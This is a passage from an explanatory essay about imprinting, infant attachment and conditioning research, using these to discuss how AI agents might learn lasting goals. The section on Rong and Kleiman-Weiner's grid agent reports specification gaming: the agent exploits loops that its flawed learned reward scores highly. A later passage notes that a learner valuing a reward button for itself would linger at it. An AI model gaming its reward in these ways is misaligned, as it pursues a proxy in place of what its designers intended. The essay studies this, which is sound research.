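Natural selection supplied the gosling's detector, but someone has to write a machine's detector before the method can help. Byrnes raised this problem with Cannell by asking whether anyone could write the code today, walk around town with it and see what it output.

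Cannell suggests two ways to get a detector. Researchers could work out which cues the human brain uses to recognise other people's feelings, such as facial expression, tone of voice and pupil size, and build detectors for those. To avoid writing a detector by hand, they could instead train a first agent in a simulated world and find the circuits in it that represent what other agents want. They could then use those circuits as the detector for the next agent, which evolution could not do because it had no way to copy a learned circuit from one brain into another.

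The second answer moves the difficulty to inspecting the first agent. The inspector must decide which of its circuits represents what other agents want, and the pointers problem returns if no circuit quite does. Byrnes calls the idea perfectly good but wants a positive reason to believe it will work. He thinks proxy matching is "very much on the right track", and his own proposals resemble it, but he does not expect the resulting goal to be identical to the one the proxy was meant to pick out. He would therefore judge a plan by the goal it is likely to produce in practice, and spend less time on whether the proxy's ideal target is the right one.

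Cannell raised a separate worry about errors in the labels. He doubted that an accurate cat detector could be trained on a collection of pictures, a fifth of which show cats, using only labels from a bad cat detector. He proposed also using what the learner has already learned about how things look. The predictor should label a picture "cat" only if the bad detector would do so and the picture is also close to the typical examples from training. It could then reject a stuffed animal that the bad detector would mistake for a cat, even if its training included no stuffed animals, because they look different from the cats it was trained on.

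This would probably help the gosling with the boot. Two views of a boot look nothing like 57 views of a goose, so a predictor that stays close to its typical examples could treat them as outliers. It would not help a gosling that met only the boot, because all its typical examples would be boots. Knowledge of how things look can correct scattered errors in the labels, but not a detector that was wrong every time.

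### After the window closes

A frozen predictor cannot adjust to changes in the neurons it takes input from. As the gosling goes on learning, a group of neurons that stood for its mother may come to stand for adult geese in general, or the concept may move to other neurons. This is called *representational drift*. A reader of Byrnes's post raised it as an objection, and added that a few hours are too short to learn everything useful about a mother, including her smell and voice. The reader also noted that a parent's bond has to follow a child whose looks change for years. Another reader replied that a mother goose looks much the same all her life, which answers the point about looks for geese but does not address drift in the gosling's brain.

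Cannell treats the same process as an advantage. He expects the learned concept to get better at picking out the same thing, so a fixed connection to it would improve without having to change. The objection depends on the neurons coming to represent something else. Both can happen, and it matters a good deal which is more common in the part of the brain that supplies the predictor's input.

Byrnes was unsure that drift is a serious problem in brains, since artificial networks are much more prone than brains to forget old learning as they learn new things. If it is serious, he doubted that there is a direct solution, because nothing independent remains after the window to identify the mother. The predictor could instead label its own examples, updating towards complete confidence whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing the mother. Byrnes thought this might keep it responding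 to her as the neurons changed, or might send it "off the rails" until it responded to patterns in noise.

The mother is usually surrounded by her brood, so each confident sighting of her would also strengthen the predictor's response to goslings. If its response to a crowd of goslings without her ever reached 95%, the predictor would begin to label goslings as the mother, and each new label would make the next more likely.

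The original detector could keep providing labels instead. That would keep the predictor up to date, but it would also supply the extra training that led the predictor to respond to "whatever sets off the detector" rather than to "mother". The designer has to weigh the risk of drift if training stops early against the risk of teaching the detector's mistakes if it continues, which is one form of the question of how long to train an agent's desires.

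If a bird's predictor freezes permanently, no other object should be able to replace the first once the window has closed. Lorenz's gosling fits this prediction, since it still preferred people after two weeks with a turkey hen. Chicks fit it less well, because a second object can reverse their preference. Even if the first preference later returns, something other than a frozen predictor must have guided them in the meantime.

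Byrnes suggests that if the imprinting circuit stops working as a goose grows up, a second mechanism, a liking for very familiar geese, might replace it. He models this on his sketch of why small children fear strangers, in which an innate detector for adult humans causes fear by default. Learned predictions of comfort can override that fear, and a pleasant hour with the stranger updates those predictions. A frozen predictor combined with a changeable sense of familiarity could produce both the reversal in chicks and the later return. On that evidence alone, this explanation would be hard to distinguish from Bateson's proposal of competing memories.

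Other results are harder to reconcile with a freeze. Chicks lost their preference for a familiar live hen after four hours away from her, but a predictor that cannot change should still score her as highly as before. A learning window that closes at a fixed age also doesn't explain why a chick's preference is harder to weaken after longer exposure to the first object.

Byrnes's list of optional features does not require the predictor to stop learning, which suggests a way to repair the sketch. In ordinary life, an imprinted chick's avoidance of strange objects would then have much of the same effect as stopping the predictor's learning.

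## Whether infants attach to whoever feeds them

In Byrnes's sketch, an innate detector picks out the mother, and reward plays a role only afterwards. In the feeding theory, which most of Bowlby's colleagues held in the 1950s, reward comes first, and the baby comes to love its mother because she keeps feeding it. If this theory were right, an infant should attach to whatever feeds it.

According to Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and loss*, this *secondary drive* theory assumes, as the psychologist Clark Hull did, that animals start with a few primary drives, for food, liquid, warmth and sex, and learn all their other motives from these. John Dollard and Neal Miller wrote in 1950 that feeding is probably "the occasion for the child to learn to like to be with others". Robert Sears explained children's dependency in much the same way, and Freud traced love to the satisfied need for nourishment.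 Bowlby objected that Hull and Freud had assumed their short list of drives without testing it.

The theory predicts that an infant with two companions, only one of which gives milk, will attach to that one, and that the attachment will fade once the feeding stops. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, thought that ordinary life already refuted the second prediction. Laboratory animals soon lose interest in a signal for food when the food stops coming (*extinction*), but people remain attached to their mothers long after they have learned to feed themselves.

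### Cloth and wire mothers

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, had been taking rhesus macaques from their mothers 6 to 12 hours after birth and raising them on bottles. He noticed that they clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when the staff took the pads away for cleaning. To compare the effects of milk and soft contact, he built two kinds of artificial mother. One had terry cloth over sponge rubber, and the other was bare wire mesh. Either could hold a feeding bottle.

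Eight newborn monkeys each lived with a cloth mother and a wire mother. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one, and a device recorded how long they spent on each over 165 days. Bowlby reports that both groups averaged about fifteen hours a day on the cloth mother, and that no infant spent more than an hour or two a day on the wire one. Harlow adds in *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) that the wire-fed infants stayed on the wire mother only as long as feeding required. Some sucked from her bottle while holding on to the cloth mother. The wire-fed infants spent less time on the wire mother as they grew older, although each feed should have strengthened their attachment to her if feeding caused attachment.

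Hours of contact are an imperfect measure of attachment, because an infant may just want somewhere comfortable to sleep. Monkeys that had both a cloth mother and a padded crib spent more time on the crib, but preferred the mother when in a strange room. Harlow therefore also tested where the infants went when frightened, by sending a mechanical teddy bear towards them beating a drum. They ran to the cloth mother regardless of which mother had fed them. After clinging to her for a while, some went to inspect the bear.

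Harlow also put four of the eight infant monkeys in an unfamiliar room, six feet in each direction, with objects to play with. When the cloth mother was there, they clung to her and then explored, returning to her between objects. When she was absent, they often froze or ran about screaming. The wire mother's presence calmed them no more than having no mother there. Other monkeys, raised with only a wire mother that fed them, were the most distressed of all, whether or not she was present. This is harder to explain with the feeding theory than the result of the original choice test, because these monkeys had never had a softer mother to prefer.

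Food had a small effect when both mothers were soft. In a later experiment that Bowlby describes, infants had two cloth mothers, only one of which gave milk. At forty days they spent about eleven hours a day on the one with milk and eight on the other. By four months they treated the two alike.

One of Harlow's infant monkeys also seems to have learned what its cloth mother looked like, as chicks do, though her blank face gave it neither milk nor comfort. The infant was born a month early, before Harlow had designed a face, so its mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days he gave the infant two cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads round until it saw only smooth wood, and did so again each time the experimenter turned them back. Later it took the heads off and rolled them into its cage. Harlow had only one monkey raised this way.

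### Limits and costs of the surrogate experiments

Harlow's samples were small, and cloth is softer than wire and also easier to cling to. Harlow thought clinging had its own effect, because infants responded differently to a cloth mother and a cloth-covered slope. They also preferred a rocking mother to a still one. Heating a cloth mother did not seem to make her more attractive, but Harlow pointed out that his laboratory was always warm. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a later observation of one infant raised with a warm artificial mother. The infant became much less affectionate when the researchers gave it a cold one, and recovered when they returned the warm one.

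Harlow claimed that an infant loves a cloth mother as much as a real one, but at the time he had only two infants living with their own mothers for comparison. His experiments are good evidence that contact matters more than milk to a young macaque that has lost its mother, but weaker evidence about everything else a mother provides.

The experiments also caused a great deal of suffering. Newborns were separated from their mothers and frightened, and Harlow's laboratory went on to use harsher procedures, including total isolation, in which an infant could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* lists total isolation among his "extreme manipulations", along with devices called the "pit of despair" and the "rape rack", and says that ethical objections would most likely rule them out. According to *Physical contact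 in parent-infant relationship*, females raised in total social deprivation ignored or abused their first young.

### Sixty babies in Glasgow

Nobody could raise human babies this way, so the evidence about them comes from watching families. In a study published in 1964, Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson followed 60 babies in Glasgow. Tutor2u's *Stages of Attachment Identified by Schaffer* explains that they visited each baby at home every month to find out when it began to show distress at separation, and from whom.

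Bowlby reports that one-fifth of the principal or joint principal attachment figures took no part in the physical care of the babies, "even to a minor degree". The best predictors of whom a baby became attached to were how quickly the person responded to it and how intensely they interacted with it. The amount of time they spent together mattered less, according to tutor2u.

The one-fifth is a proportion of attachment figures, including joint ones, so it does not mean that a fifth of the babies preferred someone who never fed them. A baby equally attached to a mother who fed it and a father who never did would supply one figure of each kind. The researchers also relied on what mothers told them in monthly interviews. Still, some babies were at least as attached to a person who never fed them as to the person who did. This counts against a defence that a supporter of the feeding theory could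 offer, which is that a baby learns from its mother to like people in general. Dollard and Miller wrote something close to this, but it would make other people weaker substitutes for the feeder.

Bowlby gives a more extreme case, from a paper by Anna Freud and Sophie Dann. Six children aged three to four had survived a concentration camp in which, apparently, their only lasting company was one another. They cared greatly for each other and for nobody else, though none of them could have fed the others. Their history was too abnormal to be good evidence of how attachment usually develops, but it shows that children can become attached to companions who have never looked after them.

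### Bonds formed under pain

Harlow's group fitted a cloth mother with nozzles that fired compressed air at infant monkeys, and sounded a buzzer before each blast. The monkeys learned what the buzzer meant, but they clung to her more tightly and so took the full force of the air on the face and belly. If attachment followed reward, they should have avoided her. Bowlby's explanation is that anything alarming makes an infant cling, even when the mother causes the alarm. The monkeys were therefore expressing an existing attachment, and the result does not show that pain can create one.

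In the early 1960s, Kovach and Hess reported that electric shocks could make newly hatched chicks follow a model more. Ratner (1976), in *Modification of ducklings' filial behavior by aversive stimulation*, shocked newly hatched ducklings either in front of the object they were imprinting on or away from it. The shocks made them more inclined to follow the object later, when it was the only one available. Bowlby's explanation may also apply here, since a duckling that has learned to expect pain might run to anything familiar.

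The results of Fisher's experiment with puppies are harder to explain as momentary fear. Fisher isolated puppies from the age of three weeks, had a machine feed them, and let them out for a short time each day with a man who walked about. He punished one group every time they tried to follow the man. When Fisher ended the punishment after several weeks, these puppies soon stopped running away, and then spent more time with the man than puppies Fisher had always petted. The punishment taught them to keep away from the man while it lasted, but it did not stop them from becoming attached to him.

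The clearest evidence that pain can teach an infant what to approach comes from rats. Newborn pups cannot see or hear, and they find their mother by a smell they have to learn. Opendak and Sullivan (2016) explain in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* that almost any odour can serve as this smell. If an experimenter pairs peppermint with milk, warmth or stroking, pups will approach peppermint, and it can guide them to a nipple in place of their mother's smell.

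In 2000 Regina Sullivan and her colleagues showed that a mild electric shock can have a similar effect. Very young pups approached an odour that had been paired with shock, while older pups avoided it. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that, with shocks of 0.5 milliamps, this change happens ten days after birth. At that age the amygdala begins to support learning to avoid an odour. When researchers suppressed the amygdala in older pups during training, the pups did not learn to avoid the odour.

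In a pup's first nine days, the learning depends on noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem. In older animals this region shuts itself off after a burst of activity, but in young pups it stays active and releases large amounts of noradrenaline into the part of the brain that first processes smells. The pup then learns to approach whatever smell is present at the time. Milk and mild shock both produce a preference through this circuit, so whether the event was good for the pup has little effect on which smell it comes to prefer.

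*From circuits to behavior* notes, however, that a strong shock or sickness can teach pups avoidance even in the first week. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes pups at the transitional age that learned to avoid the odour if experimenters shocked them alone, but to prefer it if their mother was present. Her presence lowers the stress hormone corticosterone, and when researchers restored the hormone, the pups learned avoidance even beside her.

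Opendak and Sullivan think evolution favoured attachment to a caregiver even when the care is abusive. A pup that cannot smell its mother rarely survives, so a bad mother is usually better than none. Judged by what attachment evolved to do, a pup attached to a rough mother has the right target, but a pup that approaches an experimenter's peppermint scent does not.

### A preference started with light

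Researchers study bonds between adults in prairie voles, small rodents that live in lasting pairs. In the usual test, they tether a female's partner at one end of a cage and an unfamiliar male at the other, and measure how long she huddles with each. A day together is enough for her to prefer her partner, or about six hours if they mate.

Amadei (2017), in *A Dynamic Circuit Mechanism for Social Bond Formation in Female Prairie Voles*, recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex and a region connected to it, the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the brain's reward system, while females got to know a male. The more strongly activity in the prefrontal cortex influenced activity in the nucleus accumbens, especially after the first mating, the sooner a female began to huddle. To test whether the connection helped cause the bond, Amadei and her collaborators made it sensitive to light and used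 light to activate it.

The researchers put each male in a small cage inside a female's, so that the two could see, hear and smell each other but not mate. According to Scientific American, they stimulated the connection whenever the female came near him, in the rhythm they had recorded earlier. The next day, these females preferred the caged male to a stranger, and control females did not. The researchers tested the preference only on that day, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

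The researchers stimulated the females with a light, and the females came to prefer the male who was nearby when it was on. They credited a conspicuous companion with an effect he did not cause. This evidence alone does not justify calling the light a reward, because activity in a reward pathway can also affect attention or memory.

### Was contact the reward?

These findings could mean that attachment does not follow reward, or that it does and Hull's list of rewards was too short. An infant monkey may find soft contact rewarding in itself, just as a duckling may find motion rewarding. The sight of the cloth mother would then gain value from contact through the same process that was supposed to give it value from milk. Harlow's results refute the claim that food is the main reward, but they do not rule out that process.

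Harlow has some evidence that the sight of a mother becomes rewarding to infant monkeys only after they have lived with her. He put infants in a box with a window they could repeatedly open to look out. Monkeys that had grown up with both a cloth and a wire mother opened it as often to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey, and no more often for the wire mother than for an empty box. Monkeys that had grown up with neither showed no preference between the two. When these motherless monkeys were about eight months old, Harlow gave them a cloth and a wire mother, neither of which gave milk. They screamed and kept away for a day or two, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother. In the window test, they looked at her less than at the wire mother at first, but more by the third session.

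The psychologist Jacob Gewirtz proposed a similar account of human babies, in which the rewards are smiles, attention and conversation. This account fits the Glasgow finding that babies attach to people who respond quickly. Bowlby thought it was compatible with his own view but neglected the strong innate biases of both baby and parent. He believed these biases explain why babies find smiles rewarding at all.

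If "reward" means whatever makes an infant more inclined to approach, every attachment follows reward by definition, and even the shocked pups were rewarded. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to identify the rewards before any bond has formed. They could let newborn monkeys press a lever to earn a minute on cloth, a warm surface or a rocking one, and measure how hard they work for each. If contact is the reward that creates attachment, the infants that work hardest for it should later bond most strongly with a cloth mother. Researchers could similarly test whether young rat pups will work to receive a mild shock or to escape one. If the pups work to escape it and still come to approach an odour paired with it, reward in the ordinary sense cannot explain the preference.

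A second test is extinction, in which the signal appears repeatedly without its reward. Harlow separated four monkeys from their cloth mothers at about five and a half months and found hardly any loss of attachment over the next six months. In 1959 he reported the same after eighteen months. These separations did not test extinction, because they removed the signal along with the reward, and in most of his tests the monkeys could climb onto the mother again. He came closer to testing it when he covered her with a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first, but soon used the box as a base for exploring and were much calmer than when she was absent. These sessions were short and a month apart, so they could not reveal a slow decline. Keeping her behind plastic for months would be a fairer test.

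Researchers can also block the brain's reward signals while a bond is forming. In prairie voles, blocking certain dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens prevents a preference for the partner even when the pair mate. A drug that activates those receptors can produce the preference without mating. This is the best evidence for the second view, though it concerns adult pairs, not infants.

Lambs are the most awkward case for the view that reward creates attachment. In experiments by Robert Cairns, a lamb kept alone for nine weeks within sight and hearing of a television set searched for the set when it was taken away. Other lambs became attached to dogs they could see through a wire fence, and even to dogs that bit and mauled them. Reward can explain these bonds only if the mere presence of a companion counts as rewarding, and that explanation adds little to saying that lambs attach to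 whatever is present. Contact is probably a reward that helps young monkeys bond, but there is no good reason to expect the same explanation to cover lambs and rat pups.

### When the caregiver leaves

With artificial agents, researchers can remove a reward completely and see what remains. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent to reach a green square on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver, whose only function was to give rewards, gave the agent a reward of 0.4 when it reached the square.

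After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent's success soon fell to zero. A four-step path had earned 0.4 − (4 × 0.045) = 0.22 with the caregiver present, but now it earned −0.18, while staying put earned 0. Because the agent was still learning, it stopped going. The curiosity-driven agents that imprinted on a moving object kept their habit only because the researchers had switched learning off.

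Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second neural network, which they call an *internal social reward* model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict how much reward the caregiver would give for each action in each situation. Once the caregiver had gone, its predictions took the place of the missing reward. The agent's total reward was

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P*·*R*ₛ + (1 − *P*)·*R*ᵢ

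where *R*ₑ is the cost of moving, *R*ₛ the caregiver's reward, *R*ᵢ the model's prediction, and *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Agents with this model went on reaching the square as reliably as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The model also helped in harder grids. Some agents trained with one obstacle, then for another 6,000 rounds with five obstacles and no caregiver, learning only from their own predicted rewards. They did significantly better than agents whose networks stopped updating after the first stage, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's true reward. Judging whether one step deserves reward is easier than planning a whole route, so the model can carry over to a new grid before the agent's policy does. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent for moving a boulder out of a second player's way, and the agent internalised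 that reward too.

The design resembles Byrnes's imprinting circuit, with the caregiver's rewards in place of the innate detector's labels. It offers a way for an agent to keep caring about something after the rewards that taught it to care have stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare it to Bowlby's idea that children build an internal working model of their caregivers. But the agent kept pursuing the green square and never learned to seek the caregiver, whereas Harlow's monkeys wanted the cloth mother itself. The experiment is therefore a better model of how a child might keep a parent's values than of how the child stays attached to the parent.

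The result also depends on the predictor having learned enough before the caregiver leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with a model trained on one-twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of squares it reached fell. It had found loops that the faulty model scored highly, and it kept following them without reaching the squares. This is specification gaming of a flawed reward that the agent learned for itself. Each doubling of the training data had cut the model's error about tenfold, so a caregiver who left slightly too early could leave the agent with a much worse model and would no longer be there to correct it.

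## How predictors of reward become wanted in themselves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent treated predictions of reward as reward because they built it to. Animals can come to do something similar without being designed to. When a light regularly comes on before food arrives, a hungry pigeon will walk over and peck the light. Theories of conditioning explain how the light gains value and predict which of several things that precede food will gain most of the value.

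### Cues that compete

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns about each cue on a single trial, in which one or more cues appear and a reward may follow:

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

*V*ᵢ is the value of cue *i*, or how strongly it leads the animal to expect the reward, and Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in that value on this trial. *α*ᵢ is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. *β* is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the reward. *λ* is the most value the reward can support, and is 0 on a trial without reward. Σ*V* is the total value of all the cues present. The bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected from all the cues together.

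Because all the cues on a trial share one error, they compete for value. Suppose a caregiver's call (salience 0.4) and her smell (salience 0.1) always come together just before milk. Let *λ* be 100 and *β* be 0.5, and let both cues start with no value. At the first meal the error is 100, so the call gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 and the smell gains 5. At the second meal the error is 100 − 25 = 75, so they gain 15 and 3.75. The call always gains four times as much as the smell, and learning stops when their values add up to 100. The call therefore ends with 80 and the smell with 20, although either would have reached 100 alone, an effect psychologists call *overshadowing*.

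Now suppose the call alone comes before milk until its value reaches 100, and the smell is added only then. The error is 100 − 100 = 0, so the smell gains nothing, however noticeable it is and however many meals follow. This effect is called *blocking*, and De Vos and Bolhuis looked for it in chicks using the yellow and blue cylinders. If the call had reached only 60 when the smell was added, the two would have split the remaining 40, with 32 going to the call and 8 to the smell.

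Leon Kamin reported blocking in rats in the late 1960s, and the rule was devised partly to explain it. The effect is less dependable than its place in textbooks suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes fifteen experiments that failed to reproduce it.

If an infant learned about its caregiver by this rule, overshadowing would favour her most noticeable feature over the one that best identifies her. If a loud call that every female makes were four times as salient as a smell that only she has, the call would take four-fifths of the value and the smell one-fifth. Blocking would favour whichever feature the infant met first. Similarly, if redness were four times as salient to the household robot that learned to fetch a red rabbit as the toy's being the child's own, a red oven glove would be worth 80 and the child's grey elephant 20. If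 the engineers then added a name tag to every toy but went on using red ones, the tag would gain no value, because redness and ownership together already predicted the reward. Agents trained in mazes have shown similar effects, though it is harder to know in advance what will be salient to a neural network than to a rat.

The rule also shows how training could shift value from one cue to the other. If the caregiver's call sometimes came without milk or smell, the call would lose value on those trials. The call and smell together would then predict too little milk at the next meal, so the smell would gain value. The only values that leave no error on either kind of trial are 0 for the call and 100 for the smell. Separating two cues during learning can therefore change which one the learner follows.

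### From the reward back to its first sign

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment, so it cannot explain how value reaches a light that comes before a click that comes before food. The *temporal-difference rule*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, updates the learner's estimates at every step:

*V*(*s*ₜ) ← *V*(*s*ₜ) + *α*[*r*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)]

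*s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, and *V*(*s*ₜ) is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. *α* is now just a learning rate, *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward at the next step, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The bracket is again a prediction error, but it is now the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the old estimate. The learner can therefore learn from its own later estimates before any reward arrives.

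In a simple example, a light is followed by a click and then by food with a reward value of 1, with *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9. On the first trial, the click's value rises from 0 to 0.5. The light's value stays at 0 because the click had no value yet when it followed the light. On the second trial, the light's value rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5, and the click's rises to 0.75. On the third, the light's value reaches 0.45. Over many trials, the click's value approaches 1 and the light's approaches 0.9. By then the food produces no error because the click fully predicts it. The error occurs when the light comes on, provided that nothing predicts the light.

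Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same course. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dipped when it was due.

A high value does not by itself make the learner want the light for its own sake, because the value is only a forecast of reward. Suppose the learner can keep the light on for one more step. If it does, it receives no reward and faces the same light again, so the prediction error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.9) − 0.9 = −0.09. A learner that follows these errors will stop lingering, because lingering does worse than moving on. If the light's value counted as a reward, however, the learner would receive 0.9 for every extra step in front of it. The same is true of anything that reliably precedes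 reward, including a button that someone presses to deliver it.

### Pecking a light that costs food

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes a 1968 experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, or key, on the wall of a pigeon's chamber and then gave the bird grain from a feeder below the key. The grain came whatever the bird did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials. Reward for pecking cannot explain the first peck, because the bird had not yet been rewarded for pecking. Pigeons did not reliably peck when the light and the grain came at unrelated times.

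Williams and Williams (1969) tested whether the birds kept pecking because grain often arrived just after a peck. They cancelled the grain whenever a bird pecked during the six seconds of light. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start still began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had earlier received grain for pecking, slowed only slightly and continued for more than 1,000 trials.

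The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a simple explanation of this stubbornness. If the light's value runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the bird pecks, the value moves towards the share of trials that end in food. That share is one minus the chance of a peck, because pecking cancels the food, so the value settles at one-half. The bird would keep pecking on half the trials and losing half its food, because each trial without a peck would restore some of the light's value.

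In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave pigeons a red key on which pecks cancelled the grain and a white key on which pecks made no difference, and matched how often grain followed each. The pigeons were sensitive to the cancelling rule, but it did not stop them from pecking, so they had not simply failed to notice it. In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, pigeons that could not refrain from pecking shifted to a second lit key, where pecks did not cancel the grain.

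Later experiments found a weaker effect. In one, seven of twelve pigeons never started pecking the light when doing so cancelled the food. For four of the five that did, the experimenters then changed the apparatus so that a peck no longer put the light out at once, and three of the four stopped pecking. On trials without a peck, the light had gone out just as grain appeared, so darkness had also become a sign of food. These three birds may have been pecking to produce darkness, rather than because the light attracted them. If so, they were still losing food by working for a predictor of it, but that predictor was the darkness rather than the light.

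Sanabria and colleagues saw less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, reproduced both results with one computer model, mainly by assuming that the two groups of birds differed in temperament. They tuned the model's settings by hand. The two experiments also used different procedures. In Sanabria's, the light stayed on for a fixed time, so pecking could not turn it off. That difference could explain much of the disagreement without assuming that the birds differed.

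### Coins, levers and other rats

Keller and Marian Breland trained thousands of animals for shows and advertisements, and they described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). One raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. It had trouble letting go of even one coin, and when the task required two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food. Pig after pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but weeks later began to drop them, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat. Making the animals hungrier made the behavior worse.

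The Brelands attributed this behaviour to what they called *instinctive drift*, rather than to the coins having become more desirable than the food. On this account, the trained behaviour gave way to each species' inborn ways of handling food, since raccoons rub and rinse crayfish and pigs root for their food. The psychologist William Timberlake (2001) similarly traced key pecking and much other laboratory behaviour to the way each species forages. He added that experimenters usually adjust their equipment until such misbehaviour disappears. B. F. Skinner, for example, had a rat that kept retrieving the marble it was supposed to drop down a hole, so he built a chimney round the hole.

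The two explanations account for partly different facts. Learned value could explain why the raccoon directed its food-handling at the coin rather than the floor, while instinct explains why it rubbed the coin instead of pecking it. An experiment by Peterson and colleagues, which Lewon and Domjan review, shows both influences. Rats approached and touched a lever that slid into the cage before a reward much more than a second lever that led to no reward. They licked and gnawed the reward lever when the reward was food, and mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was pleasant stimulation of the brain.

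In *Auto-shaping in rats to the presentation of another rat predicting food*, Timberlake and Grant (1975) used a live rat as the cue. The hungry rats approached the visitor, sniffed it, pawed it and climbed over it, more than rats for which a visitor's arrival did not predict food. They did not gnaw or bite it, as they should have if the cue simply stood in for food. Rats made much less contact with a wooden block that predicted food. Timberlake and Grant concluded that the cue brings out the whole set of behaviours connected with feeding in that species, which for rats includes contact with companions.

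Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a bond with a caregiver, because one animal became attractive to another by predicting food. But it measured only approach and contact, which are not enough to show attachment. Harlow's wire mother predicted milk just as reliably, but his infant monkeys left it once they had fed.

### Wanting a cue and using it

Psychologists call it *sign-tracking* when an animal approaches a cue that predicts food, and *goal-tracking* when it responds to the cue by going to the place where the food will arrive. Which one the animal does depends partly on the cue. Cleland and Davey found that rats approached a light that came before food, but went to the food cup when the cue was a clicker. Both cues carried the same information, so a predictor is more likely to become a target of approach if the animal can walk up to it and touch it.

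Whether a predictor of reward becomes wanted in itself also depends on the rat. *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats, one bred to be very active in unfamiliar places and the other to be inactive. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a tray. Rats from the active line came to approach the lever (sign-tracking), while rats from the inactive line came to approach the tray (goal-tracking). Both lines learned at about the same rate that the lever meant food, since each came to respond promptly when it appeared.

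Flagel and her collaborators measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as the rats learned. In sign-trackers, dopamine release in response to the lever grew and release in response to the food shrank, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. In goal-trackers, the food continued to trigger dopamine release, and the response did not shift to the lever. The researchers then trained other rats under a drug that blocks dopamine receptors and tested them without it. The goal-trackers had learned normally, but the sign-trackers had not. The researchers concluded that an animal can learn what a cue predicts without dopamine, but needs dopamine for the cue to become attractive.

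Besides approaching the lever, a rat can show that it wants the lever by working for it. Robinson and Flagel (2009), in *Dissociating the predictive and incentive motivational properties of reward-related cues*, let rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Sign-trackers worked harder for it than goal-trackers did. The goal-trackers mostly used the lever as a signal to go to the tray.

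A cue can also affect an animal's motivation without the animal wanting the cue itself. In an early experiment by the psychologist William Estes, rats first heard a tone before food and later learned to press a lever for food. In a final test the lever produced nothing, but the rats pressed it more whenever the tone sounded. The tone made them work harder for food, but the experiment didn't show that they wanted to hear the tone.

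Lesaint and colleagues first built their model to explain these rats, and later applied it to pigeons. It combines two systems. One learns what each action leads to and plans accordingly, so it can detect that pecking cancels food. The other uses prediction errors to attach value to features, such as a lever or a tray, and favours any action directed at a valuable feature, regardless of the outcome. The animal acts on a weighted sum of the two, and sign-trackers give more weight to the second. In this model, the tray keeps losing value because it stays in the cage between trials, when it is empty, while the lever appears only when food is coming.

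Longer gaps between trials should therefore produce more sign-tracking. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval increases sign tracking and dopamine release*. With long gaps, rats went to the lever more and the lever triggered more dopamine release, but the food also continued to trigger dopamine release after training. With short gaps, the rats mostly went to the food cup, and dopamine release shifted from the food to the cue in the classic way. This shift is therefore not a reliable sign of sign-tracking, although the 2011 results had suggested it was. Whether a rat is a sign-tracker depends on the gap between trials as well as on its breeding.

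In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) tested whether dopamine can make a cue attractive when no food follows. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons each time a cue appeared. When they activated neurons in one part of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area, the rats came to approach the cue and would work to produce it. When they activated neurons in the neighbouring substantia nigra, the cue made the rats move about vigorously but did not attract them. "Dopamine" in Flagel's conclusion is therefore too broad, since only some dopamine neurons seem to make a cue wanted.

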